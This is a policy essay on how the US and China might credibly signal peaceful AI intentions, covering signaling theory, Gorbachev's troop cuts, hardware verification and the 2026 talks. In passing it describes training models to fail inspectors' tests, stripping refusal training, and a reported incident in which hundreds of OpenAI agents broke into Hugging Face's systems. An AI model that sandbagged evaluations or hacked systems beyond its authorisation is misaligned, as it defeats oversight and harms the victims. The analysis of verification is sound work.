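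It is harder for a state to show that it is peaceful than to show that it will carry out a threat. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they often don't mind if he breaks a promise to a rival. Most reassuring acts, such as cutting the army, also leave a state weaker against everyone else, so even a peaceful government hesitates to take them. And a rising state has good reason to behave well until it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. A China that planned to overturn them later would have done the same, so the Americans couldn't learn much about China's intentions from its cooperation.

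Kydd (2000) showed that security seekers can still reassure each other if they are more willing than greedy states to take risks to cooperate. They can begin with a small deal and go on to the main one only if both sides keep their word. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates the idea with these payoffs.

| Outcome of a deal | Value to a security seeker | Value to a greedy state |
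|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the rival keeps it | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It keeps the deal and the rival cheats | −1 | −1 |

Let s be the size of the small deal relative to the main one, and t the probability each state assigns to the other being a security seeker. Suppose that security seekers keep the small deal and greedy states cheat on it. A greedy state that cheats at once expects to gain 2ts and nothing later, because nobody will trust it again. If it keeps the small deal in order to cheat on the main one, it expects s(2t − 1) + 2t. It therefore prefers to cheat at once, which reveals that it is greedy, if s > 2t. A security seeker expects s(3t − 1) + 2t from keeping the small deal and ts from cheating, so it keeps the deal if s(1 − 2t) < 2t.

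If t is 1/4, the small deal has to be between 50 and 100 per cent as important as the main one. A greedy state would behave well in a smaller deal to win trust, and a security seeker would be too frightened to take part in a larger one. If t is 1/10, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent. But some size always works, so Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first.

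That conclusion depends on how much a state gains by cheating. If cheating on the main deal gave a greedy state a decisive strategic advantage, worth 10 rather than 2, it would keep its word in any small deal up to two and a half times as important as the main one (with t still at 1/4). A security seeker still wouldn't risk a deal more important than the main one, so no size of small deal would distinguish the two. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) agree that an aggressive state on its way to dominance would give up a great deal to look harmless. They are more hopeful if the rival doubts that such dominance is possible or expects it to be temporary, because the rival then needs much less reassurance.

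People also behave less rationally than the states in Kydd's model. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, peaceful players recognised each other best when the first deal was moderately important, as the theory predicts. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts and found cooperation harder when they began with little trust, though Kydd said initial trust should not matter. Sebastian Rosato's claim that states cannot know each other's intentions therefore looks too strong, but even a good signal leaves people with a lot of doubt.

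### The signals open to AI powers

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) added two kinds of costly signal to the two Fearon had identified, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied all four to AI.

| Signal | When the state pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
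| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of them by its later conduct | Research on models whose reasoning people can interpret |

Many of these measures would show that a government is careful with AI, but not whether it is greedy. A state that hoped to dominate the world with AI would still want to keep control of it, so it would also have good reason to build testing facilities and license powerful models. Accounting for chips is a better signal of intentions, because a government planning a secret project would give up much more by doing it than a government that wasn't.

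Patell and Guest update the list for a country that might gain a decisive advantage, which they assume would be the United States. They think promises would be weak, since a country that dominated all others would have little reason to worry about its reputation. Sunk and instalment costs wouldn't help much either, because an aggressive America would accept them too. They have more hope for an escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets, recover them if it respected other countries' survival, and lose them if it didn't. However, it is hard to think of assets worth as much as world domination, or of anyone who could withhold them from a country that dominated the world.

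Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. The government could go further and require chips that block certain kinds of AI, but engineers may need several years to develop them. None of these measures would bind the next president very tightly, so Patell and Guest recommend using several weak measures together.

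A rival can also attribute a signal to a different motive. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that it is not rushing to build superintelligence. But in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Americans who accept his explanation will not find the low orders very reassuring.

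### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He said he would do so "unilaterally" (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988). The cut was a tenth of the Soviet forces, and he also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

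American intelligence had not expected this. Two weeks earlier, analysts had judged that Moscow would rather trade cuts with NATO, and that any cut it did announce might really be a reorganisation to make its units fight better (National Security Archive, 2018). On the day of the speech, Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, dismissed a "plausible but totally unfounded story of very large cuts" in a closed hearing with senators. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) recounts that news of the 500,000-troop cut then reached the hearing.

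The cuts were a good signal because NATO's greatest fear was a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which would need those tanks. A Soviet government that hoped to attack or intimidate Western Europe would have given up part of its main advantage there, while one that wanted only security would have lost much less, since the Soviet Union kept about 4.5 million troops and all its nuclear weapons. In Kydd's terms, the step was large enough to deter a greedy state from imitating it but safe enough for a security seeker to take. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave. Gorbachev had prepared the way with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in which he made large concessions on verification.

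Cost may also explain the cuts. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and a greedy government with the same expenses might have cut its army too. If half of such governments would have done so, compared with 80 per cent of security seekers, an observer who initially saw a 40 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was greedy should have lowered that estimate to 29 per cent rather than 14.

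Some people changed their minds much sooner than others. Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces, called Gorbachev's announcement the most significant step since the founding of the alliance. Italian officials complained to an American envoy that voters who felt less threatened would not want to pay for defence. But Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the incoming president, George H.W. Bush, thought an early summit would only help Soviet propaganda. By May 1989 Bush faced pressure in Europe to respond. The National Security Archive thinks at least a year of arms reductions was lost because of Bush's caution. It bases this partly on Soviet records that Scowcroft could not read at the time, which show how far Gorbachev was prepared to go.

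### Why AI is harder to check than an army

NATO's analysts knew what a Soviet tank division was for, but a data centre's purpose is harder to judge because, as Meserole pointed out, it can serve a hospital or a cyber command. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a country's politics can make this problem worse. If companies have to do what the state wants, and civilian and military industries are closely linked, foreigners can't assume that civilian AI will stay civilian.

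Kot uses this to explain part of the history of American export controls. From the 1990s, the United States allowed sales of sensitive technology to civilian buyers in China but refused sales that would directly strengthen its army. As Xi Jinping tied business more closely to national security, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones, and eventually restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country. Kot warns against generalising from a single case. But if the argument is right, China could reassure Americans by separating its AI companies from its army. This would be a credible signal because the army would lose the companies' help.

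Beijing has the same difficulty with American companies. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest also cite Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power after the company's AlphaGo program had beaten the best human players of the board game Go.

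AI models are also easy to hide. A government can keep its best model secret and show inspectors an older one, or train a model to do badly on their tests. It can copy a model in hours, whereas another missile takes months to build. Even if the government doesn't cheat, a model that was safe when inspectors tested it may be dangerous a week later, because anyone who has its files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

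### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would therefore do better to start with hardware, which is expensive, bulky and hard to copy.

| What to check | How inspectors could do it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared sites | Smuggle chips, or make them in a secret factory |
| Data centres | Find them in satellite images, then visit | Spread the work over many small sites |
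| Electricity | Study grid records and the heat from cooling equipment | Generate power privately, or blame another user |
| Training runs | Have chips record their work, then repeat samples of it | Alter the records, or disguise training as ordinary use |
| Test results | Run agreed tests together on a secure computer | Withhold the best model, or train it to fail |

Electricity use can reveal a large training site but may not reveal the same number of chips spread across smaller ones. A chip of the kind companies used for large training runs in 2024 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and would be very hard to hide. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would need about 14 megawatts apiece and look like ordinary data centres. Training one model across ten sites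 is slower and harder, but a government that expected inspectors might think it worthwhile.

The chip records are incomplete too. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, which makes those chips easier to track. But as American export controls push China to make more of its own, fewer of the chips it uses will appear in the records of Nvidia and its suppliers.

Imperfect checks can still be useful. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of greedy states would take the reassuring step. If half of the other greedy states could fake it, 60 per cent of greedy states would appear to have taken it. The official's estimate would fall only from 40 to 33 per cent, which is exactly at the limit for restraint. If inspectors caught enough fakes that only a tenth of the other greedy states succeeded, her estimate would fall to 19 per cent.

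Patell and Guest, drawing on 2025 studies of verification, write that China would have to believe two things to be sure that American AI didn't threaten it. The first is that the American models it knows about can't help dominate it, or would refuse to. The tools for checking this are still at an early stage, and testing a model closely might teach Chinese experts how to build a better one. The second is that there are no secret models. To show this, the United States might have to let foreigners track most of its large stocks of chips, which it would probably find very intrusive.

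Even if inspectors could do both, a harmless AI might help scientists invent a dangerous weapon or help build a more dangerous AI. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to verify than a ban on models that could give a country dominance, because inspectors could measure computing power without judging what a model might do. But it would be cruder, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

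Inspectors mainly learn what a state can do. But a government that lets them in also reveals something about what it intends, because inspections would cause much more trouble for a government with a secret programme.

### The talks of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the visit had made discussion of the subject more pragmatic. But when Asia Times (2026) described plans for the talks that summer, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. An offer to talk can look like weakness to a rival, which is another reason governments hesitate to make one.

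According to the Los Angeles Times, the two governments were supposed to hold at least one meeting on AI before Xi's September visit to Washington, but a week before the visit they had not. At the summit they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for all AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's description of the dialogue's purpose, which is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". That description does not commit either country to discussing AI far more capable than people, or to not building it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

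On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

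| Step | What it has cost | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to talk, May | Almost nothing | When it was made, the agenda and what a result would look like |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September | Officials' time and a little criticism at home | Whether it covers superintelligence in the narrow sense |
| Incident channel, September | Little until a government has to admit an accident | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
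| Exchange of testing methods, announced in November | Little so far, but more if it reveals what models can do | Which tests, and whether the two sides will share results |
| Human control of military decisions, November | Nothing yet, but possibly speed in battle | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

An agreement to talk is only weak evidence that a state is a security seeker rather than a greedy state. If 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of greedy states would agree to talk, an official who saw a 40 per cent chance that the rival was greedy should lower that estimate only to 39 per cent. Talks can still be useful, because negotiators need somewhere to work out more demanding commitments, and regular meetings give each side a chance to notice when the other's aims change.

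The incident channel serves a different purpose, which is to keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have likened it to a Cold War hotline, or "red telephone". In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it only from the victim. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken a runaway experiment for an American attack. A prompt call, backed by records, could prevent that. But the call would only clear up a misunderstanding about a particular accident. Beijing could believe the American account and still think that the United States meant to dominate it, and that much broader misunderstanding could be driving the race.

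Using the channel could be a costly signal, because a government that reported an accident would embarrass its own companies and reveal something about their models, but this will depend on the rules. When the two governments announced the channel, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what the two sides would tell each other.

The Shenzhen understanding would require the greatest sacrifice if both sides kept it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and waiting for a person to approve each decision would slow it down. But Liao also wants clear rules on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may simply accept what a machine recommends. An inspector could hardly tell whether a commander had thought about a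 recommendation before approving it.

The terms of the understanding are also uncertain. It does not appear in any written statement released after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much smaller category. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's even broader and vaguer version, in which Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision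 to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

Washington was sending other signals at the same time. It tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. CSET warns that a government's signals can contradict each other in this way. A Chinese official comparing them would probably give more weight to the chip rules than to a conversation, because the rules cost American companies sales.

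### Doubts about enforcement

Before the September summit, top American officials doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement with China on AI, and Trump's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing's fear of uncontrollable AI would make it want a negotiated solution, especially while it saw itself as the weaker side. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expected few or no guardrails and thought this probably suited both leaders.

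Kyle Chan, who is more optimistic, told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed increasingly willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind. Falling behind makes a deal more likely, but it also makes China's willingness weaker evidence of its intentions. Yoder's argument about rising states implies that even a greedy country has reason to favour limits when it is behind, because they would hold back the leader. The United States would give up more by accepting the same limits while it was ahead, so Beijing would learn more about American intentions.

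Trump has shown little interest in doing so. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants both countries to accept mutual monitoring, so that each would find out if the other built AI that improves itself. This would answer the officials' objection about verification if the monitoring tools worked, but governments are unlikely to pay for better tools while they assume no agreement could be verified.

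As of 5 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they were expected to discuss mainly tariffs. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding, or a list of incidents that each side must report, would require little of either government and make it possible to tell later whether either had broken its word. An exchange of figures on large data centres, with visits to a few of them, would be more like Kydd's small deal. It would not endanger either country's security, but a government with something to hide would have a reason to refuse.
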